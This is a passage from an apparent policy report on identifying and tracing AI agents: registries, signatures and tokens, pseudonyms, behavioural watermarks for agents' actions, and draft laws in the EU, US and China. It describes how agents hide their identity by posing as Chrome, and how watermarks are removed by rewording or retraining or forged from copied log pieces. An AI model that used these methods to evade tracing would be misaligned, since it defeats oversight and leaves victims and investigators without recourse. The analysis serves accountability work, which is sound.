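A register with one entry per operator is small and cheap to run, but it has the same weakness as the platform signature, since one entry may cover thousands of users. If each agent has its own entry, a service can block one agent without blocking the others, but somebody has to issue and cancel entries for agents that may exist for less than a second. A central registry could share this work with operators by checking each operator and letting it number its own agents. Investigators would then depend on the operator's records.

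Mittelsteadt and colleagues list three ways to run a registry. Major agent platforms could each keep a central one, a group of organisations could run a federated one, or the registry could be decentralised. For agents that deal with critical infrastructure, they suggest governments consider a registry run by the sector or the state. A more centralised registry is a more attractive target for attackers.

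Whoever runs the registry sets the conditions for entry. Agent Community, a site critical of Cloudflare's programme, objects that operators must apply, comply with the company's policy and reach a minimum volume of traffic, and that Cloudflare removes inactive entries. A traffic minimum makes sense for a company sorting traffic for paying customers, but in a compulsory scheme it would exclude small operators from a register the law required them to join.

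Ramil and colleagues propose a way to identify agents without a registrar. Each agent's identifier is derived from its own public key, and a shared record, usually a blockchain, stores the public keys and any revocations. Other parties, such as auditors, can issue signed credentials about the agent. Ramil and colleagues argue that this design suits agents that are copied and retired at machine speed across platforms that share no registrar.

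The design's threat model assumes attackers can register valid identifiers at almost no cost, so a valid identifier alone would not help a victim much. The design therefore requires collateral against each agent's actions and ties the agent to a human who authorises it for a limited time, though somebody still has to establish who that human is.

Payment systems have a similar gap. *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* (Srinivasan, 2026) describes x402, a protocol for payments between machines that had processed more than 75 million transactions by December 2025. An agent using x402 can sign with the key to a digital wallet, which Srinivasan regards as proof that a specific user authorised it. But a wallet key has no legal name attached, so police would have to get the name elsewhere, for instance from an exchange where the owner bought the currency.

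### Who can revoke an identity

In Web Bot Auth, only the operator can withdraw a key, by removing it from the key directory. Websites may keep accepting the key until their stored copies expire, and the sample directory in the specification allows them to store it for a day. If the operator is the criminal, each website has to block the address for itself.

Tokens let more people intervene, since the user can withdraw permission and the issuer can cancel the token. A service can find out quickly by checking each request with the issuer, but this gives the issuer a record of every service the agent uses. Otherwise, the service must wait for the token to expire. Nagabhushanaradhya recommends short lifetimes for access tokens to keep that wait brief.

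A regulator could go further and let the victim of an attack revoke an agent's ID everywhere. In the hospital example, this would have stopped the hijacked agent at every insurer at once. But it would also let one false report halt a hospital's claims. It would probably be safer to let any service block an agent on its own systems and report it to the registry, which would decide on a wider suspension after reviewing the evidence and hearing from the operator.

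### Stolen keys, fresh identities and rival formats

A thief who has an operator's private key can sign requests as that operator until websites stop accepting the key. Tokens can be easier to exploit because many are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. *OAuth Proof of Possession Tokens with HTTP Message Signatures* (Richer, Parecki and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to bind a token to a key that its rightful holder keeps, so that a thief would need both. The proposal is an individual draft with no formal standing at the IETF.

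A careless website can also attribute a request to the wrong operator even if no key has been stolen. An attacker could publish a key in their own directory and visit a website, which stores the key. The attacker could then sign a second request with the same key but give OpenAI's directory as the key's source. If the website searches its stored keys without checking which directory each came from, it will attribute the request to OpenAI, which cannot detect or prevent the error. Meunier and Major therefore require websites to look up the key and the directory address together.

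An attacker can also keep changing identity. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect sophisticated attackers to switch agent IDs, as they already switch internet addresses, so that nobody can track their behaviour over time. Meunier and Major accept that Web Bot Auth does not stop an operator from abandoning one address and setting up another. Registration fees, identity checks or tighter limits on new agents would make this harder, but would burden honest newcomers just as much.

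Services also face a growing number of formats, including Web Bot Auth, OIDC-A, MCP-I (for agents that use the Model Context Protocol), and products from Microsoft and Okta. Mittelsteadt and colleagues count dozens of incompatible frameworks and see no front-runner. An insurer would have to support several or accept that it cannot read some agents' IDs.

The overlap may be smaller than these numbers suggest. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, compared the AI work of two standards bodies and found less direct duplication than one might expect. Web Bot Auth and OIDC-A could work together, with the Web Bot Auth signature showing which operator sent a request and the OIDC-A token showing what the agent may do. But two formats that both describe permissions do compete, and a premature mandate could commit a whole sector to the one that does not become the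 standard. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want operators of critical infrastructure to agree on a common baseline with bodies such as NIST and the IETF, without waiting for the AI companies to settle on one.

### Agents in an ordinary browser

The insurer in the hospital example could check a token because the agent used an API, a channel built for software. Many agents instead open ordinary web pages and click through them as a person would. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect agent IDs to be much weaker there, because a website may not be able to tell the agent from a human visitor and has no easy way to ask for its ID.

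If the browser runs on a platform's servers, the platform can sign the agent's requests, as it does for Cloudflare's signed agents. An agent in the user's own browser is harder to mark because it uses the user's internet connection and often an account the user has already logged in to. The browser's maker could build in a signing key, but a determined user could probably extract it and use it to sign anything. A separate key for each user would avoid that problem but identify the user to every website.

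Some products do not identify themselves. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found that six of its 30 agents presented themselves like the Chrome browser and connected from home or local internet addresses. The makers of one tool, BrowserUse, advertise that it gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human". *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of how to recognise browsing agents, concludes that voluntary systems such as Web Bot Auth are ineffective against agents that do not identify themselves. According to Srinivasan, Amazon has sued Perplexity, alleging that Perplexity's Comet browser identifies itself as standard Chrome when an agent is in control.

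Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and established businesses, accepts that an agent in a customer's browser may be indistinguishable from the customer. He advises checking signatures and permissions where software provides them, and limiting the action in every case. A bank could cap transfers, ask the customer to confirm anything unusual, send a receipt and let them undo the payment. These measures protect the customer from a hijacked agent or a thief with their password without the bank having to work out who is clicking, but they don't help to trace an attacker afterwards.

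### What an agent's identity reveals about its user

The more a token contains, the more a service can learn about the person behind the agent. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a flight that accommodates a medical condition, stays below a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. Their browsing history would show only that they had looked at airlines, but the agent's instructions reveal their health, budget and plans. If several services can recognise the same agent, they can combine what each knows.

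Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn that delegation chains could also expose confidential business processes and relationships between organisations. They add that keeping detailed records for investigations may conflict with the European data-protection principle that organisations should hold no more personal data than they need.

Often a service doesn't need to know who the user is. Flanagan points out that a service can verify that an agent has permission to do something without learning who gave the permission. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes a token that links an agent to its user's existing credentials without exposing the user's identity. With it, the agent could, for example, read a newspaper the user subscribes to.

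Where a service needs to recognise a returning user, a pseudonym may be enough. An operator can compute one as

*p* = H(*k*, user, site),

where *k* is a secret that only the operator knows. A user has the same pseudonym on every visit to a site, so the site can block an abuser. On another site the pseudonym is different, so the two sites cannot match their records by comparing pseudonyms. The secret is essential. If the operator merely hashed an email address, anyone with a list of addresses could hash them all and look for a match. How well something like Cloudflare's Hashed User ID protects people depends on details of this kind.

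Such pseudonyms conflict with some of the security benefits that supporters of agent IDs hope for. LLMutual's warning about Agent85CTQ helps other insurers only if the agent uses the same ID with them. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want persistent IDs for this reason, whereas Meunier and Major advise against long-lived, globally unique key identifiers unless strictly necessary. One compromise is to send complaints to the operator, who can trace each pseudonym to an account and stop the agent everywhere, but this works only if the operator is honest. Separate rules may therefore make sense, with persistent IDs for agents that act for organisations in sectors such as health care, and pseudonyms for agents that run errands for private individuals.

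Selective disclosure lets the holder of a credential reveal only part of it. Commonly, the issuer adds a random number to each statement in the credential, hashes the two together, and signs the list of hashes. To prove one statement, such as "may submit claims", the agent shows the signed list together with that statement and its random number. The insurer recomputes that hash and finds it in the list, but learns nothing about the other statements. Because the signed list is the same each time, two services could compare copies and discover that they had dealt with the same agent. The issuer can prevent this by supplying a batch of single-use credentials. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, can also avoid the problem. Mittelsteadt and colleagues note that such privacy-preserving techniques add complexity and that few systems use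 them yet.

The registry is also a risk, since a database linking every agent to a named person and to the services it had visited would be valuable to criminals, foreign intelligence services and the state that set it up. The registry could instead hold only the names of operators, while each operator keeps its customers' names, which it often already has for billing. A thief who broke into the registry would then get a list of companies. An investigator would have to ask the registry for the operator's name and then ask the operator for the customer's, and a court could oversee the second request.

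Cloudflare argues that a system for limiting traffic can be at most two of decentralised, anonymous and accountable, according to sysdesign-wiki's summary, *Cloudflare — Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026). A government that makes marks compulsory has chosen accountability. If it also wants users to remain anonymous to the services they visit, it will need an intermediary that both sides trust and that can identify the user, and rules on when that intermediary must give up a name.

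## Watermarking an agent's actions and outputs

Signatures and tokens work only when an agent presents them. A watermark can help even if an investigator has only a log of the agent's actions, because the pattern is in the actions themselves.

### Why marks in text disappear

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and separate code picks one at random according to those probabilities. The best-known text watermark changes this last step. It uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to choose a random-looking "green" list of tokens, which the code makes somewhat more likely to be picked. A detector with the key can then identify marked text by counting green tokens, because marked text contains more of them than ordinary text would by chance. Google uses a related scheme, SynthID-Text, in Gemini.

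Much of what an agent's model writes never reaches the person who wants to check it. The model behind a social-media agent may write a full sentence about bookmarking a travel post, but the website receives only a click on "bookmark" and a tag. *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 29 commercial agent platforms, 82.8% of which showed outsiders only the agent's actions, not its reasoning. The paper also points out that a single decision takes many tokens, so a watermark that nudges the choice of each token mostly changes the wording. A marked agent might write "purchase" instead of "buy" and still open the same page.

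Text watermarks remain useful where the output is text, such as an email or a forum post, but an agent that clicks, transfers money or runs commands needs a mark in its choice of actions. *AgentMark* reports a test that used both kinds of mark together on 149 logs of agents using tools. The detector found the text mark in 96.6% of cases, and the mark in the actions stayed readable.

### Biasing an agent's choices

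Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Guide*, proposed an early scheme of this kind. It separates what an agent decides to do, such as bookmarking a post, from how it does it, such as which tag it adds, and marks only the decision. Each step goes like this:

1. The model gives every option a probability, for example 0.4 for bookmarking, 0.3 for tagging and 0.3 for liking.
2. The secret key and the number of the step determine which options count as marked. Suppose only bookmarking does.
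3. The software multiplies the probability of each marked option by 1 + γ, where γ is the strength of the bias, and rescales the results to add up to 1. With γ = 0.5, the probabilities become 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.
4. It picks an option at random using the new probabilities, and the agent carries it out.

A detector with the same key works out which options were marked at each step and counts how often the agent chose one. If *X* of *N* choices are marked, and chance alone would produce a share *p*₀, it computes

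*z* = (*X* − *Np*₀) / √(*Np*₀(1 − *p*₀)),

which is how many standard deviations the count lies above the expected number.

Huang and colleagues tested this on a simulated social network with six possible behaviours, half of them marked at each step. They gave agents six personalities and ran each personality for 50 steps, twice with the watermark and twice without. The watermarked agents averaged a *z* between 4.24 and 4.67, which means about 40 to 42 marked choices out of 50. No unwatermarked agent scored above 1.41, so a threshold of 2 separated the two groups perfectly. But with only 12 unwatermarked runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be over 20%. They didn't test logs with missing entries or measure whether the watermark made the agents worse at their tasks.

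The bias was probably strong. At the minimum strength the test allowed, an agent with no preference would pick a marked option 60% of the time, and these agents did so about 80% of the time. *AgentMark* measured how much a similar biasing scheme reduces performance. On household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, the success rate fell from 89.5% to 78.8%, and successful runs took 26.1 steps on average instead of 19.7. On two other sets of tasks, the loss was only 1.4 and 2.3 percentage points. A small bias does more harm in a long task because one odd choice affects everything after it.

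An and colleagues also ran Agent Guide with three small models on three benchmarks. Its *z* never rose above 1.83 across the nine combinations, so it would have missed every marked agent at the original threshold.

### How many choices it takes

Suppose an investigator has a log of 200 choices, and half the options were marked by chance. An unmarked agent should make about 100 marked choices, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½) = 7.07. If the log contains 130, then

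*z* = (130 − 100) / 7.07 = 4.2.

An unmarked agent would score this high in about one in 90,000 logs by the normal approximation, or about one in 75,000 by an exact count. A log of only 20 choices with 13 marked has the same 65% rate, but its *z* is only 1.3, and about 13% of unmarked agents would score at least as high. At a rate of 65%, *z* equals 0.3√*N*, so doubling the score takes four times as many choices.

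How much a score of 4.2 proves depends on why the investigator tested that log. If other evidence already points to one operator, the score is strong confirmation. If the police screen 10 million innocent logs, the same threshold produces about 110 false accusations. If they also screen ten logs that did come from the marked agent, more than 90% of the accusations would still be false. Testing every log against the keys of 1,000 operators would raise false matches to about 110,000.

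An investigator checking 10 million logs against one key would need a threshold of about 5.6 to expect only 0.1 false accusations. Reaching that threshold takes some 350 choices at the same 65% rate. With the threshold of 2 that Huang and colleagues used, the investigator would accuse roughly 200,000 innocent agents. A law that admits watermarks as evidence should therefore limit the false alarms in a whole search, because the number allowed by a per-log limit depends on how many logs the investigator checks.

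This arithmetic assumes that the choices are independent, but an agent's choices aren't. An and colleagues explain that each action depends on the one before, and that in their scheme a situation can recur and bring back the same marked options. Unusually high counts therefore occur by chance more often than the formula predicts. If the true standard deviation were twice as large, 130 marked choices would give a *z* of only 2.1, and about one in 60 unmarked agents would score at least that high.

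Their remedy is to score the same log with the real key and with many random keys. If *r* of *M* random keys score at least as high as the real one, the probability of so high a score by luck is

*p* = (1 + *r*) / (*M* + 1).

An innocent log has no connection to any of the keys, so the real key is no more likely to stand out than a random one, and the dependence between choices affects all the keys equally. But with the 1,000 random keys used, *p* cannot fall below about one in 1,000. At that level, screening 10 million innocent logs would produce about 10,000 false accusations. Reaching one in 90,000 takes about 90,000 random keys per log.

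### Encoding an identifier without changing the odds

AgentMark, which comes from largely the same team as Agent Guide, avoids bias altogether. It also encodes an identifier, so a detector can read which agent or customer a log belongs to instead of getting only a yes or no. Take an agent that is buying a ticket:

1. The model gives probabilities of 0.5 for searching, 0.3 for booking and 0.2 for asking the user.
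2. The software turns these into groups whose members are equally likely. The group with only "search" gets a probability of 0.2, "search or book" also gets 0.2, and "search, book or ask" gets 0.6.
3. It hashes the secret key together with the current context, *K*ₜ = H(*K*, contextₜ), and uses the result to pick a group.
4. The next bits of the identifier, scrambled so that they look random, decide which member of the group the agent chooses.

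Booking still has a probability of 0.2 × ½ + 0.6 × ⅓ = 0.3, and the other two options keep theirs. The detector rebuilds the group from the key, the context and the list of probabilities, then reads the bits from the option the agent chose. A group of two holds one bit, a group of three holds one or two, and a group of one holds none, so a step with only one sensible option can't carry a mark.

Task success hardly changed. With the model DeepSeek-Chat, it went from 89.5% to 89.3% on the ALFWorld tasks that biasing harmed most, from 96.8% to 97.5% on a second ALFWorld set, and from 59.9% to 59.7% on ToolBench, where agents call web services. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it fell somewhat more on the first ALFWorld set, from 70.6% to 67.8%, but rose slightly on the second set and on ToolBench.

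However, the mark holds little information. Agents on ToolBench embedded about half a bit per step and five bits per task. Giving each of a billion users a separate identifier takes 30 bits, so an investigator would need the logs of about six tasks by the same user, and more to guard against false matches.

The watermark tolerates missing entries because each embedded bit is the sum, modulo 2, of a random selection of the identifier's bits. Each bit that survives gives the detector one equation, and with enough equations it can solve for the identifier, whichever steps are missing. With Δ more equations than the identifier has bits, the chance of a unique solution is at least 1 − 2^−Δ.

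The spare equations also reduce false alarms, because an unmarked log yields random values that soon contradict each other. In 1,000 simulated trials for each setting, false matches fell below 1% with eight spare bits, and none occurred with 14 or more. The theoretical rate for 14 is 2^−14, or about one in 16,000, which would still produce about 600 false matches among 10 million logs. Reducing the expected number to less than 0.1 would take 27 spare bits.

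Rewording does far more damage. In one test, a language model rephrased what the agent had seen at each step without changing any facts. The agent then made the same choice only 49% of the time, and the detector recovered the correct bits at 17% of steps. *Semantic Behavioral Watermarking* notes that this test kept each step's key fixed. In real use the key depends on the exact context, so a reworded log would also give the detector the wrong key.

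The detector also needs the probabilities the model gave at each step. A bank that has recorded an agent's transfers doesn't have these, so it can't read the mark without the operator's logs. A law that relied on AgentMark would have to require operators to keep those logs.

### Marks that survive missing steps

Agent Guide uses the step number to choose which options to mark, so if the log is missing its fifth entry, the detector compares every later choice with the wrong options. An and colleagues use the previous three actions instead. For example, the key always marks the same next actions after "search, open, compare", wherever that sequence occurs in the log. The detector checks every run of four consecutive actions separately.

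One deleted entry can spoil at most four of these stretches. If 10% of the entries are missing at random, about 66% of the stretches remain whole, and if 30% are missing, 24% do.

The scheme draws eight sets of marked options at each step and favours options that appear in several of them. If *P*(*b*) is the original probability of option *b*, and *s*(*b*) is how many of the *m* sets contain it, the new probability is proportional to

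*P*(*b*) · exp(γ*s*(*b*)/*m*).

With the default γ of 2, the watermark multiplies the probability of an option in all eight sets, relative to that of an option in none, by up to 7.4.

The tests covered 200 ToolBench queries, 50 ALFWorld tasks and 100 steps on a simulated version of Reddit, with three models of about 3 to 4 billion parameters. In eight of the nine combinations of model and test setting, *p* was 0.001, the lowest value the test could give, and in the ninth it was 0.01. None of the nine unmarked logs came close to triggering a false alarm. Detection stayed nearly perfect when a few actions were missing and declined gradually as more went missing, whereas Agent Guide's detection failed.

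An and colleagues write that their watermark preserves the agent's usefulness, but they give no task-success figures. In their experiments, the software raised the probability of every option to at least 0.2 before applying the bias, so an option to which the model had given almost no probability could have a real chance of being chosen. Anyone who wants to mandate this scheme for agents that handle money or medical records should first ask how many tasks the watermarked agents completed.

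### Marks that survive rewording

The sequential scheme still depends on the exact names of actions, so renaming a tool breaks it. *Semantic Behavioral Watermarking* attaches the mark to groups of similar actions instead. Software converts the descriptions of 2,128 tools into numbers that represent their meaning, then uses those numbers to sort the tools into 100 groups. The key and the previous action's group determine which groups are marked. If someone renames "find flights" to "search air travel", the tool will usually stay in the same group, so the mark will survive.

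The tests used 600 ToolBench tasks with each of five open models, from 3 to 14 billion parameters, and pooled the logs of 20 tasks for each detection. At a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the semantic scheme detected 71–84% of complete logs and 49–66% of reworded ones. A version tied to exact names detected all the complete logs but only 5–17% of the reworded ones. On ALFWorld, the semantic scheme detected 92–97% of reworded logs, and the exact-name version detected at most 1%.

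The paper also compares several schemes on the same logs from one small model:

| Condition of the logs | *AgentMark*, 64-bit identifier | *AgentMark*, 16-bit identifier | Sequential scheme (reimplemented) | Semantic scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77% | 97% | 100% | 78% |
| Actions renamed | 0% | 63% | 5% | 53% |
| 30% of steps missing | 36% | 88% | 91% | 48% |
| Both | 0% | 30% | 5% | 34% |

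The paper's claim that renaming actions defeats AgentMark is true only for the 64-bit identifier, which many of the logs could barely hold. With a 16-bit identifier, AgentMark detected more renamed logs than the semantic scheme did, and its theoretical false-alarm rate was about one in 65,000 instead of one in 100. The semantic scheme detected more logs only when someone had both renamed actions and deleted steps, and even then it missed two-thirds of them.

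Agents with the semantic watermark made the same choice as unmarked agents 72–83% of the time. The tools in the ToolBench tests returned no real results, so the experiment can't show whether the differing choices were harmless alternatives or mistakes. A false-alarm rate of 1% rules out mass screening because it would wrongly flag 100,000 of every 10 million innocent logs. The scheme would be more useful for comparing a log with a few suspects.

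### Who holds the key

All four schemes use the same secret key to place the mark and to find it, so anyone who can check a log can also build an agent whose logs pass the check. Digital signatures do not have this weakness. Researchers have designed a text watermark that anyone can verify, but none of the four behavioural schemes allows public verification.

If only the operator has the key, a victim has to ask the operator to test the log. The operator would be judging evidence against itself, and could falsely report that it found no mark. A regulator with copies of every operator's key could run the test itself, but a single break-in would compromise all the keys.

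As a compromise, operators could deposit the keys with an independent laboratory that runs the tests and reports only the results. The laboratory should limit who can request a test and how often, because someone trying to remove a mark could use the results to check whether they had succeeded. Operators could also use a different key for each customer, so that one leak affects only one customer, but the laboratory would then have to try many more keys on each log, which would produce more false alarms.

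Someone who steals an operator's watermark key can run an agent that carries the operator's mark and commit a crime with it, and the log will wrongly implicate the operator. The leak also helps a guilty operator, who can dismiss genuine evidence as a forgery. Changing the key protects only future logs. An older log is still useful as evidence if a third party stored a timestamped hash of it before the leak, because nobody could have forged it with the stolen key. A rule on watermarks should probably require such hashes from the start, since operators may not discover a leak for months.

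### Forged marks

An attacker may be able to forge a watermark without the key. An and colleagues report that a model trained on a watermarked model's text can inherit the watermark, so the new model's owner can produce text that passes as the original model's. *Semantic Behavioral Watermarking* claims to be the first study of such forgery for agents' actions.

In a simple version of the semantic scheme, the groups of actions are public. An attacker who had seen a single marked log could work out enough of the pattern to forge the mark in every attempt. The paper's defence makes the grouping depend on the secret key, which reduced successful forgeries to 21% of attempts. A finer secret grouping reduced them to 1.2% in the best configuration, about the rate of false alarms, and to at most 9% in the others.

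The defence covers only actions the attacker chooses afresh. Attackers who built new logs from copied pieces of a genuine one passed the check 76–98% of the time, about as often as the owner's own logs. Making the detector check longer sequences didn't solve the problem once the attacker knew about the change. The paper reports this as an open weakness and doesn't test whether an agent could carry out the forged sequences.

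Mixing copied and ordinary behaviour worked less well. Logs with three quarters of their steps copied passed 44% of the time, and logs with half copied passed 12%. But an attacker who can submit three separate logs at the 44% rate has an 82% chance that at least one will pass.

Investigators can compare a suspicious log with the operator's own records and look for long identical passages, which would suggest copying. They should also check where the log came from, because a log that a bank recorded while the agent was connected is much harder to fake than a file from an anonymous accuser. If the agent signed its requests to the bank, a forger would also have to steal the signing key. A matching watermark alone is a reason to question an operator, but a conviction would need supporting evidence of this kind.

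### Whether a watermark can resist removal

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark strong if nobody with realistic computing power can remove it without making the output significantly worse. They proved that no strong watermark is possible under two assumptions:

- The attacker can judge how good an output is as a response to the prompt.
- The attacker can make random changes that preserve quality reasonably often, and repeating them can lead to a wide range of other good outputs.

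Under these assumptions, an attacker can efficiently turn a marked output into an unmarked one that is at least as good, without having the key or knowing which scheme is in use. Zhang and colleagues argue that both assumptions are realistic and will hold more widely as models improve, because a model that can write a good answer can usually recognise one.

The result doesn't rule out weak watermarks, which resist only a specified set of changes. Zhang and colleagues think these can make misuse harder but won't stop a determined attacker. The robustness claims for the 2026 agent schemes are of this weaker kind, such as surviving a certain share of missing steps. An and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of text watermarks in which Pang and others found trade-offs between usefulness, robustness, and resistance to removal and forgery. The semantic scheme has a similar trade-off, because it resists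 rewording better but handles missing steps worse.

The proof may apply less directly to actions than to text. A student can rework an essay before anyone sees it, but a criminal can't edit a bank's record of a completed transfer. To keep the watermark out of that record, the criminal would have to change the agent's choices beforehand without spoiling the task. However, Zhang and colleagues note that a prompt with only one good answer leaves no room for a watermark. Agents often have only one good choice, for example when a payment form has a single button.

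### Open-weight models

Someone who runs an open-weight model can avoid most watermarks without attacking them. The model only supplies probabilities for the next token, and the green list, the bias and the hidden identifier are all in the separate code that picks the token. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović et al., 2025) explains that users who control this code can sample from the model's original probabilities. A developer who wants the watermark to stay has to build it into the weights, so that the model's probabilities contain the pattern.

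Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether five such marks in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 survived ordinary modifications, since people routinely adapt open models and share the results. The marks mostly survived compression, which lets a model run on cheaper hardware. None survived broad further training of the whole model. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detectors found 81–99% of marked texts before this training and only 10–29% afterwards. Training on mathematics damaged the mark less in general text but weakened it in mathematical text. Embedding the mark over a much longer period helped in a small older model, but not enough to withstand prolonged retraining, and it would be expensive for a large model.

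*Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) presents a method that makes these marks more durable when users merge several models by blending their weights. The method recovers part of the mark that further training had weakened. Before merging, the mark is about as easy to detect as with an older method.

*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) puts the watermark in the model's last layer. Its detector found almost all marked passages of 200 tokens. After another model paraphrased the passages, the detector still found 91% of those from Llama 2 and 79% of those from Mistral, both open models. Further training weakened all the watermarks, but this one less than its rivals.

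Most agents use models trained to follow instructions. After Bakshi and colleagues gave a watermarked Llama 2 model this kind of training, the detector still found the watermark in every news-style passage, but in only 70% of the answers to instructions.

OpenStamp has two further drawbacks for a legal rule. Its score compares how likely a text is under the marked model and under the original, and the typical score of unmarked text varies with the source. Bakshi and colleagues therefore can't give a general false-alarm rate, so a court couldn't calculate the odds of a false alarm as it could in the example of 130 marked choices. The developer must also keep the original weights secret, so the method can't be used for any model whose unmarked weights are already public.

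These experiments on open-weight models all tested for marks in text. If an agent turns that text into clicks, a mark in the weights may disappear, as an ordinary text watermark does. Even if the mark survived, an investigator would still have to find out who was running the model, as with any mark of this kind.

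## Writing the legal duty

A mark becomes compulsory only when a law names someone who must apply it and sets a consequence for leaving it out. The drafter must decide whom to bind, what triggers the duty, what the agent must disclose, who checks compliance, and how heavy the penalty is. Lawmakers in the European Union, the United States and China have chosen differently, and most of their texts do not yet bind anyone.

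### Which texts are law

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, which is binding legislation, requires providers of AI systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the outputs so that software can detect them as artificial. As of November 2025, Article 50 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the Digital Omnibus, a package of proposed amendments, would give systems already on the market until 2 February 2027 (Chan 2025, *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50*). The later date depends on the final text of the Omnibus.

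Under the plan Chan describes, a Code of Practice covers paragraphs 2 and 4 of the article, and guidelines from the European Commission cover the rest. Providers don't have to follow the code, but doing so counts as evidence of compliance. Neither document can add a duty that the article doesn't contain.

Three relevant bills are before the US Congress, all at an early stage. The *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), or H.R. 9915, would restrict software that visits websites without disclosing its identity and purpose. Representative Laurel Lee introduced it on 23 July 2026, and it went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce.

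Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act (*Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026*; U.S. Senate, 2026) would create a federal registry for agents that act for consumers. Many reports describe only the June discussion draft. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and it is pending before the Senate Commerce Committee.

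The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the standards agency NIST write security standards for organisations that use agents. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced it on 3 September (Sabin, 2026, *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, Axios). Any of the three bills that has not become law will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

New York's legislature has gone further and passed a bill, the *New York Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act* (New York State Senate, 2026), or S9934, which covers software that visits news sites. The bill still needed Governor Kathy Hochul's approval after the final vote on 5 June, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York Becomes First State to Ban Bots That Scrape News Sites* (2026), so that article's headline is misleading. The bill was still awaiting approval on 13 October, according to three lawyers,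 Martinez, Eissa and Brandenburg (2026), in *Web Scraping Digest*.

*Full list* (Clark, 2026) reports that Hochul finished acting on a batch of 61 bills on 23 November, signing 40 and vetoing 21. One of the vetoed bills would have required generative AI systems to warn users about inaccuracies. Anyone relying on S9934 will need to check whether it was in that batch. Even if Hochul signed it, its wording may still change, because she approved at least five of the bills in exchange for amendments next year.

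In China, the Cyberspace Administration and two other central bodies issued the *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents* on 8 May 2026. Secondary accounts give different impressions of its force. Yang's *China issues guidelines to regulate, promote AI agents* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, calls the document "guidelines", while Digital Policy Alert's database entry *China* (2026) lists it as adopted. Both descriptions are accurate, but neither means that the document legally binds companies.

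The Opinions are worded mostly as a plan. In the translation published with Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, the government is to "explore the creation of agent registration platforms" that would manage digital identities for agents, but this does not require anyone to register. The Opinions also promote national standards for connecting agents to each other. A Chinese standard's code shows whether it is mandatory (GB), recommended (GB/T) or only guidance (GB/Z). The 2026 national standard on agent interconnection therefore creates a duty only if it is coded GB or if another rule requires companies to follow it.

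| Text | Status | Whom it binds | Trigger | What it requires | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Binding law, due to apply from 2 August 2026, with a later date proposed for older systems | Providers, usually the developer | Generating synthetic content | A machine-readable mark on outputs | National authorities; up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| H.R. 9915 (US) | Introduced 23 July 2026, in committee | Anyone who deploys or directs a bot | Likely harm to a website, or posing as a human | Disclosure of identity and purpose | Federal Trade Commission and states; up to $53,000 per violation |
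| S9934 (New York) | Passed 5 June 2026, awaiting the governor on 13 October | Operators | Harm to a news source | Disclosure of software, version, company and purpose | State attorney general; up to $15,000 a day per violation |
| S. 5051, AI AGENT Act (US) | Introduced 21 July 2026, in committee | Agent providers and large platforms | Using a large platform's interface for agents | Registration and proof of authorisation | Federal Trade Commission; civil penalties and removal from the registry |
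| Stop Rogue AI Act (US) | Announced 3 September 2026 | Most organisations only voluntarily; pressure on federal contractors | Deploying agents | Inventory of agents and tamper-proof logs | Mainly through federal contracts |
| Implementation Opinions (China) | Policy document issued 8 May 2026 | Mostly tasks for government bodies | Depends on the sector | Work towards registration and digital identities | Left to other laws and to sector regulators |

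### Whom the duty binds

Article 50(2) binds the provider, which the AI Act defines as whoever develops an AI system, or commissions one, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. For an agent, that is usually the developer. Binding developers is efficient because one company can add a mark to every copy it ships. But a developer often doesn't know who is running a particular copy. Chan suggests that providers add a pseudonymous tag for each user, which a social network could quote when it reports abuse. This works for agents that run on the provider's servers, but not for copies that other people run.

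New York's bill binds operators, defined to include individuals and businesses, their affiliates, and their "beneficial owners". Including the owners makes it harder for someone to run an unmarked crawler through a shell company and leave the shell company to pay the fine.

The 17 July draft of H.R. 9915 applies to those who "deploy, direct, or cause to be deployed" a stealth bot. If a traveller asks a hosted agent to compare hotel prices, the hosting platform deploys the agent, the traveller arguably directs it, and a developer who made it hide its identity by default may have caused the deployment. An enforcer could pursue whichever of them is easiest to reach. But the traveller never sees what the agent tells a website and can't correct it. Drafters could protect ordinary users by making them liable only if they knowingly turn off or falsify a mark.

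Warner's bill would also bind the services that agents visit. The discussion draft covers online platforms with at least 50 million American customers or subscribers in any of the previous 12 months, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). These platforms would have to provide an interface through which registered agents can do what their users are entitled to do. A regulator can easily find a platform of that size, but may never find an anonymous operator. However, the bill's main purpose is to stop platforms from shutting out their competitors' agents. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't deal with an agent that controls the user's own browser and appears to the platform as the user. Such an agent could skip both the interface and the registration.

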